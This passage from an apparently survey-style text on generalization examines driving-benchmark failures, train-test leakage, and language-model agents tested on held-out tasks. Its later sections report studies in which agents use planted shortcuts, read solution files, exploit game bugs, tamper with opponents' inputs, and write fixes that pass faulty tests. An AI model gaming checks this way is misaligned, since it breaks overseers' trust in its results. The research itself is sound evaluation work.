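De Haan and colleagues' remedy also treats the problem as one of finding the right cues. If the input has $n$ features, the expert might be responding to any of $2^n$ sets of them. They train a single network to imitate the expert using randomly chosen sets, then let it act with different sets and favour those that earn high returns. Alternatively, they ask the expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions vary most between sets. Both methods need information that the original recordings don't contain.

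### Matched routes in Fail2Drive

Changing one thing at a time makes failures easier to explain. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) presents a CARLA benchmark built on this principle. Its 200 routes average 219 m and form 100 matched pairs in Town 13, a large map with residential, industrial and rural areas. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one uses a standard CARLA situation or an ordinary stretch of road, while the other adds a change from one of 17 new scenario classes. Nobody may train a model on the new scenarios.

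The new classes fall into four groups:

- Some add things that a driver should ignore, such as roadworks in another lane or a crowd on the pavement.
- Others require the car to steer around something unfamiliar, such as a car parked at an odd angle.
- A third group requires it to slow down or stop for an unfamiliar reason, such as an animal crossing the road.
- The rest call for behaviour that is rare in standard CARLA data, such as waiting at a blocked road.

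Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models and a rule-based expert, running each three times. The table shows the percentage of routes completed successfully.

| Model | Standard routes | Changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6% |
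| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8% |

The average relative drop for the learned models is 22.8%. In absolute terms, their average success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%.

The expert's 95.3% shows that nearly all the changed routes are solvable, but not necessarily from a camera image, because the expert gets the true state of the simulator. It also isn't evidence that hand-written rules generalize better, because the team had extended the expert's rules to cover the new scenarios.

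### The blocked road and the painted wall

In one scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. Gerstenecker and colleagues score each scenario by combining the success rate with a driving score that accounts for infractions. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5% on blocked roads, even though the simulator gives it the exact positions of objects. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop of the four strongest models, 26.7%, but it also failed to stop reliably. In one run it correctly detected the vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed and crashed.

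Another scenario puts a wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. The four strongest models scored about 100 on the matching routes without a wall and 0 with it. SimLingo, a vision-language model with one camera, planned a path along the road in the picture and identified a car there. It may have been trying to follow the road but misperceived where the road was. That wouldn't explain the failure of PlanT 2.0, which has no camera, and is a weaker explanation for TransFuser++, which has a laser scanner as well as a camera.

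Both scenarios have a weakness as matched pairs. The standard route has no obstacle, so the changed route differs in what the car has to do as well as in what it sees. The models had trained only with obstacles they could get past and may never have learned to wait for one to disappear. They can brake, since scenarios with unfamiliar reasons to slow down lowered the same four models' scores by only 7.2% on average. Most likely, they had not learned when to wait and fell back on following the lane.

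The roadworks scenarios offer better evidence about which cue a model follows, because the standard route already requires a lane change. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 on that route. When the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign blocking the lane, it scored 0. On another route, it swerved to avoid a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone would normally be. The model could change lanes and was given the position of every object, but it responded to an arrangement of cones rather than to whether the lane was clear. "Change lanes at cones" is a proxy for "go around obstacles", but it covers only one manoeuvre and is hardly a goal for the whole drive.

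Even a well-matched pair doesn't always show why a model failed. With snow or stickers on the stop signs, SimLingo's rate of stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33%. The model still stopped, but too far from the line, and CARLA penalized it for that. The violation rate alone could be mistaken for a failure to recognize the signs. Results for single scenarios are also based on few routes, since 100 pairs divided among 17 classes is about six each.

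### What a town split can show about goals

A high score in a new town shows that the model isn't relying on rules specific to the old one, such as "turn left at the church". But new towns, like new CoinRun seeds, keep the simulator's own regularities, so adding more towns would do little to expose a model that steers toward target points. A low score may only mean that the model lacks the skill to handle the new roads or textures.

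A tester can test a model's goals in a familiar town. For example, the tester could choose a straight road in Town 1, where the model has driven well for hours, and move one target point three metres onto the pavement. If the car drives onto the pavement to reach it, unfamiliar scenery can't be the reason. The tester could then repeat the test in Town 2, which the model has never seen, to find out whether the car also follows misplaced points there, using unmoved points on the same roads for comparison.

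## How do test environments leak into training, and how is it found?

A test town or test level is of little use if the model has in effect already practised there. *Leakage* is any route by which information about test environments reaches training or the choice between models. The warehouse robot could run into five kinds:

- *Duplicated levels.* The generator happens to produce the same floor plan twice, once for training and once for the test.
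- *Shared places or assets.* The test puts the parcel somewhere new, but in a building where the robot has trained.
- *Shared generator templates.* Every building is new, but the program that draws them always leaves a gap in the shelves beside the parcel, and the robot learns to look for gaps.
- *Choosing on test results.* The designers train 20 robots and keep the one that does best in the test warehouses.
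- *Exposure in pretraining.* The robot's vision network learned from online videos, and someone had filmed a few of them in the test warehouses.

### Inflated skill and hidden goals

Leakage is best known for making a model look more skilled than it is. *LIBERO*, a popular test for robot-arm models that follow written instructions, may be an example. Models that scored above 90% on it fell to 0% when *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. The paper attributes the drop to memorized movements and layouts. The changes may also have made the tasks harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much of the original scores came from memorization.

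Leakage can also hide a proxy goal. An earlier section described a contrived goal, "reach the cheese in these mazes, and the corner in all others", which training would not normally teach a network. If the test mazes leak into training, the network can learn this goal, because it is then rewarded for reaching the cheese in exactly those mazes.

Suppose that every test warehouse keeps the parcel and the red door apart, and that a share $\ell$ of these warehouses also appeared in training. The robot has memorized where the parcel is in each of those. Everywhere else it drives to the door, and bumps into the parcel 5% of the time. Its success rate in the test is

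$$\ell + 0.05(1-\ell).$$

With $\ell = 0.9$, this is 90.5%, so a tester would conclude that the robot seeks parcels. But in a new building, the robot would almost always go to the door.

The leaked levels might instead have taught the robot to seek parcels everywhere, much as moving the coin in 2% of training levels taught CoinRun agents to seek the coin. The test score would be about the same in either case. The studies below measure inflated skill. None was designed to find a hidden proxy goal, but some of their results show how a model could hide one.

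### Driving through familiar streets

NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark for driving models, consists of recorded drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A model gets the sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds. A short simulation then carries out the plan while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, progress and comfort. Leaving the drivable area reduces it to zero.

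The training and test sets contain different recordings, but mostly of the same streets. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes lay within 4 metres of a training scene. Discarding those scenes would have left only about 1,260 of the 12,146 in the test set. Instead, they divided each city into regions and assigned each region to training, validation or testing, which cut the overlap to 0.2%. The few remaining cases lie at the borders between regions.

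They then trained four models on both the original split and the new one. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and a laser scanner, while Latent TransFuser (LTF) and DrivoR use only cameras. The fourth, Ego-MLP, gets only the car's own motion, so it can't recognize a place. Poh and colleagues compared the two versions of each model under two schemes:

- In *Original vs. Geo*, each version takes the test that belongs to its own split, as it would on an ordinary benchmark. The two tests contain different scenes.
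- In *Never Seen In Training*, both versions face the same 7,941 scenes, and neither has trained on any of them. The version from the original split may have trained on other drives through the same places, but the version from the new split has not.

| Model | Own test: original split | Own test: new split | Same scenes: original split | Same scenes: new split | Loss on the same scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
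| DiffusionDrive | 87.7 | 85.6 | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| LTF | 80.7 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.1 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.9 | 67.2 | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

On each version's own test, LTF appears to have lost almost nothing and Ego-MLP to have improved. Poh and colleagues attribute this to the different mix of scenes in the two splits. On the same scenes, all the models with sensors lost 3.4 to 6.1 points, while Ego-MLP lost 1.5. Ego-MLP's loss is a rough estimate of the effect of other differences between the training sets, which would leave about 2 to 4.5 points attributable to memory of places.

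### Where the loss occurs

Poh and colleagues checked whether the original training set simply produced better driving models, which would give those models an advantage everywhere. They sorted the 7,941 scenes by whether a training drive from the original split had passed within 5 metres in roughly the same direction. In the 6,769 scenes where one had, the version of DiffusionDrive trained on the original split led by 6.9 points. In the other 1,172 scenes, it led by only 0.7. DrivoR's lead was 4.0 points in the first group and 0.3 in the second.

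LTF's original version led by 5.0 points in places where a training drive had passed and trailed by 2.8 points elsewhere. That reversal came from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. For Ego-MLP, the difference between visited and unvisited places was within the margin of error.

So the original models drove better only in places they had seen in training. Training on the exact test scene raised DiffusionDrive's score by about 7 points, hardly more than training on another drive through the same place did. Holding out recordings but not places therefore did little to prevent leakage.

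Most of the loss came from complete failures. DiffusionDrive scored zero in 5.4% of scenes with the original split and 10.6% with the new one, while its average over the remaining scenes fell by only 1.4 points. It often planned a path that left the road.

### Roads that no camera could see

DiffusionDrive and LTF also draw an overhead map, which gives more direct evidence of memory. About 65% of the map area is outside every camera image or hidden behind an obstacle. Poh and colleagues scored the predicted road by its overlap with the true road, where 1 is a perfect match.

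| Model and split | Visible road | Hidden road |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, original | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| DiffusionDrive, new | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| LTF, original | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| LTF, new | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The new versions' scores show that a model can infer a fair amount of hidden road from its sensor data. But the original versions drew hidden road almost as well as visible road. These models use only current sensor data, so they can't have detected the hidden parts a few seconds earlier and must have learned them from training drives.

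Drawing maps doesn't cause the memorization, though. When the researchers removed the map task from training, DiffusionDrive's loss hardly changed (from 5.6 to 5.5 points in a single training run), and LTF's grew from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR never had a map task and still lost 3.4 points.

At a wide crossing in Boston without lane markings, both original models took the path that the training drives had taken. Of the new versions, LTF turned right and drove out of the drivable area, and DiffusionDrive drifted left. A model that has learned to read and follow the road will drive almost the same way at a familiar crossing as one that has learned to go where earlier drives went, so a test there can't tell them apart. Leakage could hide a proxy in this way, although a missing skill would explain the new versions' mistakes just as well.

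### A contrary result

Löwens, Funke and Condurache had earlier concluded in *Driving on Memory* (2026) that memorized locations were unlikely to be the main reason for high scores. When they removed every Pittsburgh scene from DrivoR's training data and tested it only on Pittsburgh scenes, using NAVSIM's second version, its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. When they did the same with two towns in Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in the CARLA simulator, the success rate rose from 24.1% to 27.7%.

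Poh and colleagues reply that the test was different. NAVSIM's second version has a second stage with rendered views from off the recorded path, where remembering a recorded drive may help less. They repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF on recorded scenes from the first version. Both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities, while Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

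The two results are compatible because they come from different models and different scenes. Poh and colleagues didn't repeat the Pittsburgh experiment with DrivoR or test on the rendered scenes, and they leave open whether memory helps there. Memory may also account for less than their 11 points, since removing a whole city removes all practice on that city's kind of streets. The regional split is better evidence, though it leaves the CARLA result unanswered. In that split DrivoR trained on all four cities and still lost points, mainly at places it would otherwise have seen in training.

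In their main experiment, Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's live camera input with stored features from earlier drives at the same location, so the model had no view of current traffic. It still scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored features. A disjoint split wouldn't fix this separate weakness, because a model in a new place could still get most of its score from the fixed road layout while using little information about other cars.

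### Duplicates in generated problems

Generators can produce duplicates if they have too few possibilities to draw from. If a generator picks evenly among $N$ possible problems and the training set contains $n$ independent draws, the expected share of test problems that also occur in training is

$$1 - \left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{n} \approx 1 - e^{-n/N}.$$

With 200 training levels and $2^{32}$ possible seeds, as in Procgen, only about one in 20 million test levels would also be a training level. *DRED* (2024) still excludes the training levels from its Procgen tests. But the share of repeated levels reaches 23% when the number of training levels is about a quarter of the number of possible seeds.

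The bAbI tasks, a set of short generated stories with questions, had a similar amount of overlap between training and test data. *StepGame* (2022) reports that 23.2% of the test samples in task 17 also appeared in the training set. For task 19, the paper compared only the question and the sentences needed to answer it, and found that 80.2% of these combinations appeared in training. A search for identical whole stories could have missed many of them, because irrelevant sentences make two copies of a problem look different. StepGame's own generated problems had a 1.09% overlap by a similar count. All of it was among problems with a single reasoning step, where few different problems exist.

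### When a model learns the generator

Even when the training data contains no duplicates of test questions, a model can learn patterns in how a program generates them from published examples. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines CLadder, a program that uses templates to generate yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Many questions about average effects, for instance, give the probability of an outcome without and then with some treatment, and ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question contains the word "increase" or "decrease" nearly always gives the right answer, even if the problem includes a causal diagram and five other probabilities.

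Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions. A random forest, a simple statistical model that combines many decision trees, got 87% of them right from surface features of the text. Four language models that probably had little or no exposure to CLadder initially scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000.

Recent commercial models regularly score above 90% on these questions, and Clarke and colleagues think the models have probably learned the templates from public copies of the data. The researchers removed the background conditions and the causal diagram from each question, which a formal solution needs, and five leading models lost at most 4.2 percentage points. With some or all of the probabilities removed, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On CounterBench, a similar set of questions from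 other researchers, leading models scored about 50%.

This is strong evidence that the questions can be answered without reasoning about the diagram, but weaker evidence that the models can't reason about it. A model that could reason about the diagram doesn't need to if comparing two numbers is enough to answer a question. Also, nobody outside the companies knows what the commercial models trained on. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so at least some of the patterns it learned carried over, while the commercial models' methods did not.

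Clarke and colleagues suggest building generators from real systems, keeping the generator and its output private, or always reporting the score of a simple model trained on the public examples. The last suggestion takes little work and would also apply to game levels. If a small program given only the positions of the walls can predict where the coin is, the level generator has a template that an agent could learn.

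### Choosing models on test results

Test levels are no longer held out once designers use them to choose a model or its settings. Choosing this way favours models that happened to do well on those levels. Suppose 20 versions of the robot are equally good and each fetches the parcel half the time. On 100 test levels, each measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. The extra nine points are luck and would disappear on new levels.

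*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures this kind of leakage in image recognition. It compares the test accuracy of two models, one chosen because it performs best on the test data and the other because it performs best on held-out data from the training domains. The difference shrank as the number of test domains grew, because a model is less likely to fit several domains at once by luck.

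The random seed that governs a training run causes a similar problem. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) searched for good training settings on one set of seeds and tested them on another. On Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, the best settings from one search method did more than four times worse on the new seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends using separate distributions for training, validation and the final test, and holding out whole scenarios as well as seeds.

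In a test of goals, selection could affect which goal the chosen robot has, as well as adding luck to its score. If the 20 robots differ in what they seek, choosing the one that fetches the most parcels may find one that seeks parcels, or one whose rule happens to work in those buildings. Only tests in buildings that played no part in the choice can show which.

### Is it enough for test problems to be unseen?

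Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, argue that being unseen has become too weak a criterion for language models trained by reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training split and another, the "oracle", on the test split itself. They then scored both copies on the test split. If $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{test}}$ are the accuracies of the copies trained on the training and test splits, the *Oracle Performance Gap* is

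$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}.$$

The table gives the results in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Three of the benchmarks contain mathematics problems, and HeadQA contains medical exam questions. The last column shows the gap after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written answers.

| Benchmark | Before training | Reinforcement learning, training split | Reinforcement learning, test split | Gap | Gap with imitation |
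|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05 | 34.6 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66 | 36.0 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53 | 32.0 |

With reinforcement learning, training on the test problems themselves gave almost no advantage over training on the training split. Chen and colleagues found similarly small gaps with a Llama model and with another training algorithm. They conclude that the two splits are so alike that a good score on unseen problems is no longer much evidence of generalization.

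Another possible explanation for the result is that this training memorizes very little. The oracle still got about a quarter of the MATH problems wrong after five passes through them. Its reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so it never saw a worked solution to copy. A model that can't memorize its training problems will have a gap near zero on any benchmark whose two splits are similar, including a good one. The contrast with imitation is also less clear than it looks, because the copy that imitated the test answers did no better than the original model on three of the four benchmarks.

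Another possibility is that both copies were trained on the test problems during pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem test set. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any problems from a newer benchmark word for word.

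Chen and colleagues try to rule out prior exposure by noting that the trained model outperformed the original. But Wu and colleagues found that random rewards improved the Qwen model's performance on MATH-500 while giving no reliable gain on newly generated arithmetic problems. Improvement on old problems may therefore reflect better recall or a better answer format. Exposure is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because the Llama models show little sign of having memorized MATH-500 and their gap was also small.

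Chen and colleagues' other experiments support their conclusion better than the gap does. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 similar problems, then tested it on unseen problems grouped by how closely their text resembled the training problems. Its score rose 7.25 percentage points on the most similar group and fell 2.5 on the least similar. In another test, they rewrote problems to include a false rule, such as doing addition before multiplication, and asked the model to apply it. Accuracy was 74.8% on ordinary problems but 41.2% on the rewritten ones, and in the examples they give, the model used the normal rule.

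On an ordinary problem, "follow the stated rule" and "follow the usual rule" give the same answer, so no number of ordinary problems could have distinguished the two, whether or not the model had seen the problems in training.

### Finding leakage by distance and duplicate search

When the environments are physical places, the simplest check is to measure the distance from each test sample to the nearest training sample. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) did this for models that draw road maps. Over 80% of the test samples in one popular dataset, nuScenes, and over 40% in another, Argoverse 2, lay within 5 metres of a training sample. On splits without this overlap, some methods lost more than 45 points of average precision, a score out of 100, and some design choices mattered less than researchers had thought.

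The radius is partly a guess until someone checks it against performance. In NAVSIM, the original models' advantage was largest within 2 metres of a training drive and indistinguishable from zero beyond 5 metres, which supports a limit of about 5 metres for those models.

For text and code, researchers usually search for runs of words that appear in both the training and test data. *Tev* (2026) describes 1,170 generated environments for training computer-using agents, and none of their task descriptions shares a run of 13 words with any test task. The same search found 156 such runs shared by two related test sets, so the method can detect overlap. *Tmax* (2026) found no overlap between its own training tasks and two tests of the same kind, and at most 0.5% overlap for another dataset.

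If a search for long shared phrases finds nothing, that rules out copying but little else. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites evidence that such searches miss paraphrased test items. *Rufus-Air* (2026) adds a search for training examples with similar meanings, followed by a manual check, but states that it still can't exclude all leakage. A phrase search would also miss a shortcut shared by two differently worded problems.

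### Matched retraining

Overlap alone doesn't prove that a model benefited from it. To test for a benefit, researchers can train two copies that differ only in whether they had the suspect data, then test both on the same levels. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) does this with language models, and gives both copies the same total number of training samples so that the amount of training can't explain the difference. Poh and colleagues similarly compared training sets of 85,109 and 83,945 scenes. They trained DiffusionDrive and LTF three times on each split, and the models trained on the original split did better in all 18 pairings.

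Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, so they look for signs that it memorized the test, as Wu and colleagues did with their truncated problems. Exposure during reinforcement learning is harder to detect. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors did little better than guessing, and proposed a better one. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) instead look for changes in the model's internal activations.

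Matched retraining could also uncover a hidden proxy goal. If the warehouse robot fetches parcels in the test but its designers suspect leakage, they can train a second robot without the suspect buildings and run both in the same test. If the second robot skilfully drives to the red door instead, the first one's success depended on the leaked buildings. The designers would still need to test the first robot in new buildings, with the parcel and the door apart, to find out whether it learned from the leaked buildings to seek parcels or only learned where a few of them were.

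## What do held-out task families show about language-model agents?

A language-model agent usually receives its goal in words, such as "buy a blue kettle for under 30 dollars." It then acts by writing commands and reading the replies. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning in a few text environments, then test them in others with new commands and tasks. Most of these tests measure skill, but a smaller group provide more evidence about goals because they let the agent choose between doing the task and doing something else.

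### Training in one environment and testing in four others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), Xi, Guo and colleagues trained two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in one of five environments at a time. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, a set of questions to answer with a search engine; TextCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft; ALFWorld, a simulated household; and BabyAI, a grid world. The table gives the larger model's average scores out of 100, with scores in its training environment in bold.

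| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | **86.50** | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | **46.12** | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | **80.88** | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | **92.00** | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | **88.79** |

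The model gained about 41 points on average in the environment where it trained, but only 3.4 points in the others. Some of the transfer is easy to explain. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole shopping request into WebShop's search bar. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details, and its WebShop score rose from 28.59 to 47.07.

BabyAI training instead cut the larger model's WebShop score to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36, and the larger model improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which don't supply a list either.

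Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found more forgetting than transfer in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama model initially succeeded in 18.0% of tasks in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Its success rate there fell to 13.8% after training on WebShop, to 13.0% after training on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), and to 10.0% after training on ALFWorld. The larger drop after ALFWorld is surprising, because its household chores resemble laboratory work much more than Sokoban does.

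SciWorld wasn't really held out here either. The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues first trained the model on expert demonstrations from that environment, along with its own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. The comparison therefore measures how much of that earlier training the model retained.

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to how much text the agent has to read at each step in the training environments and how long its plans have to be. They acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish this, so they also tested the effect of the amount of text by adding irrelevant details, such as a monitor in the kitchen showing a shopping page, to half of the training episodes. The average score outside the training environment improved in all six comparisons, by 6% to 43% relative to its earlier value.

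### Why these scores say little about goals

If the top search result in a training shop is nearly always the right product, an agent could learn either to buy what the customer asked for or to buy the top result. These goals lead to different purchases in a new shop where the top result is a 45-dollar kettle and the 30-dollar kettle the customer asked for is further down. A low average score across many new shops could mean that the agent buys top results or that it can't work the menus.

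Xi and colleagues had another language model sort their agents' failed runs by type of error. In WebShop, errors of memory or consistency made up 4.3% of failures for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. These categories describe mistakes, which suggests that the agents lost or lacked skills, but they can't show that an agent was pursuing a different goal if nobody has named that goal.

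Unlike CoinRun agents, language-model agents receive instructions, which makes their failures harder to interpret. An agent that buys the wrong kettle may have misread the request, forgotten it, or learned during training to pursue something else. To tell these explanations apart, a tester needs an environment where the agent understands the request, can carry it out, and has something else it might prefer to do.

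### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues built such environments on a small scale. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of an entire grid and asked it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. Rotating the grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal did not significantly change the model's performance, so it wasn't just heading for the same corner every time.

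In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. It made few wrong moves, and 75% of those took it towards the key.

In a third set, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. A model that had no preference and always finished one of the routes would pick it up about 50% of the time. But a model can favour one route for reasons unrelated to the key, such as a habit of moving up before moving right. The right baseline is how often it crosses the same square when no key is there, much like the invisible coin in CoinRun. Arghal and colleagues ran the same grids without the key.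 The model succeeded in 75.5% of those runs and 71.4% of the runs with the key, but with about 100 runs in each condition, a difference of four points could easily be due to chance.

The attraction to keys resembles the hoarding in Keys and Chests, but the cause is less clear. Langosco and colleagues knew what reward their agent had received, whereas Arghal and colleagues prompted a finished model whose training rewards they didn't control. The model may have learned from text about games that keys are worth having. The prompt also explained what a key does, so the model may have picked it up in case it needed it, which would be misreading the map rather than desiring keys. The model also planned poorly in the two-route grids, where only about three quarters of its moves were optimal.

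### Shortcuts that testers plant on purpose

Other researchers give agents a realistic job and plant an easy way to cheat. Because the researchers know where the shortcut is, they can check whether an agent used it.

*BAITBENCH* does this with machine-learning tasks. The agent receives training data and a public test set, and its job is to write a program whose predictions score well on the public set. A hidden set, which the agent never sees, shows whether the program works on new data. In one task, each row of data comes from an entity, such as a particular user or device, and the number to predict is

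$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is a list of 50 features, $\beta$ gives their weights and $b_e$ is a fixed offset for entity $e$. A program can learn the weights from the data, but the features contain no information about the offset. The shortcut is to look up each entity's average in the training data, which works on the public set because the same entities appear there. It fails on the hidden set, where all the entities are new.

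Another task has near-copies of the public test rows hidden in its training data. In a third, the labels are random, so an honest agent can only report that there is nothing to learn.

Seven agents did 180 runs each. In half of the runs, the prompt included an added rule against relying on leaks, duplicates and similar shortcuts. Two language models judged whether each submitted program cheated, and the table gives the percentage of runs they classified as cheating.

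| Agent | Told only to raise the score | Also told not to use shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All agents | 60.2 | 54.0 |

The results without the rule are hard to interpret because the prompt asked for a high public score and didn't imply that future data would come from new entities. A statistician who expected the same users to return would also use their past averages. With the rule, the prompt states what the designers want, and "raise the score" and "raise the score honestly" call for different programs. The 54.0% figure is therefore more informative. Six of the seven agents also named the shortcut or questioned the method in most of their cheating runs, so ignorance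 doesn't explain much of the cheating.

Kimi K2.5's cheating rate is low partly because it often barely attempted the task. It logged no experiments in 99 of the 178 runs that the judges assessed, and those runs can't show whether it would cheat if it tried. In the runs where it did log experiments, it cheated 46.8% of the time.

Results on the hidden set support the judges' verdicts for the two tasks with a numerical target. The median increase in prediction error from the public set to the hidden set was about 1.0 for programs classified as cheating and 0.01 for the rest. However, the judges had seen the hidden scores, so this isn't an independent check.

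### Cheating that a program can detect

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, detected cheating without judges. They added a small simulated file system to text games such as Wordle and Battleship and planted four kinds of opportunities to cheat in it. Single-player games could have a bug in the game's code or a file containing the solution. Two-player games could have a file containing the opponent's instructions or a file that inserts text into what the opponent reads. A program recorded every action, so it could flag any use of these opportunities with certainty.

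Twelve models played 21 games, in five sessions of three games each. They cheated in 17.2% of sessions on average, with rates from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates also varied widely with the kind of cheating. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of sessions but tampered with the opponent's input in only 5.7%. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited the bug 28% of the time. A tester who had planted only one of the four opportunities to cheat would have ranked the models quite differently. The rates for the bug are based on only about 25 sessions per model.

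In further experiments with five models, cheating generally became more common as the games got harder. Forbidding it reduced it but didn't eliminate it. In ten-game Wordle sessions, three models often played several games before they first cheated, and after that they nearly always cheated again. Once a model has found the solution file, it no longer has to search for it, which is a plainer explanation than calling the behavior "addictive", as Roth and colleagues do.

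Automatic detection establishes what the agent did, but not always why. The program counts any reading of the solution file as cheating, even if the model opened it to find out what it contained. Exploiting a bug or rewriting the opponent's input is harder to do by accident. Models that are bad at exploring will also appear more honest than they are. Roth and colleagues report how often each model wins without cheating, which measures its skill at the game but not at finding the files.

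### Is this goal misgeneralization?

An agent that looks up entity averages gets a high score on the measure it was told to improve. Within the task, this is specification gaming, because the measure is flawed. Whether cheating in a new environment counts as goal misgeneralization depends on what the agent's earlier training rewarded.

Suppose a company trains a coding agent on tasks whose tests accept only correct programs. An agent that aims to pass the tests then earns the same reward as one that aims to write correct programs. If the agent later exploits a faulty test, it has learned a proxy goal from a correct reward. But if some of the training tests were faulty and the agent earned rewards for exploiting them, it is continuing to do what training rewarded. The two agents could behave identically, but the first needs training tasks that separate the two goals, while the second needs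 better tests.

Faulty tests are common enough that the second explanation is hard to dismiss. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems in which tests determine whether a fix is acceptable. Rajan asked models to write fixes that pass the tests without solving the problem. An attempt counted as a success if the fix passed and behaved differently from the reference solution on at least one input, though such a difference isn't always an error. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, succeeded on 57.8%.

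Rajan also checked 873 passing solutions from the data used to train an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference solution in a situation that the problem description covered. A language model reviewed the mismatches and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong despite passing the tests. So this agent learned from some faulty rewards, and outsiders can't rule out the same for commercial models.

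*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats the two problems as closely related because in both the model gets better at optimizing the available signal while drifting from what the designers care about. That describes the result fairly, but it still matters which problem occurred, and researchers can be sure of that only when they control the training.

### Following learned cheating into other tasks

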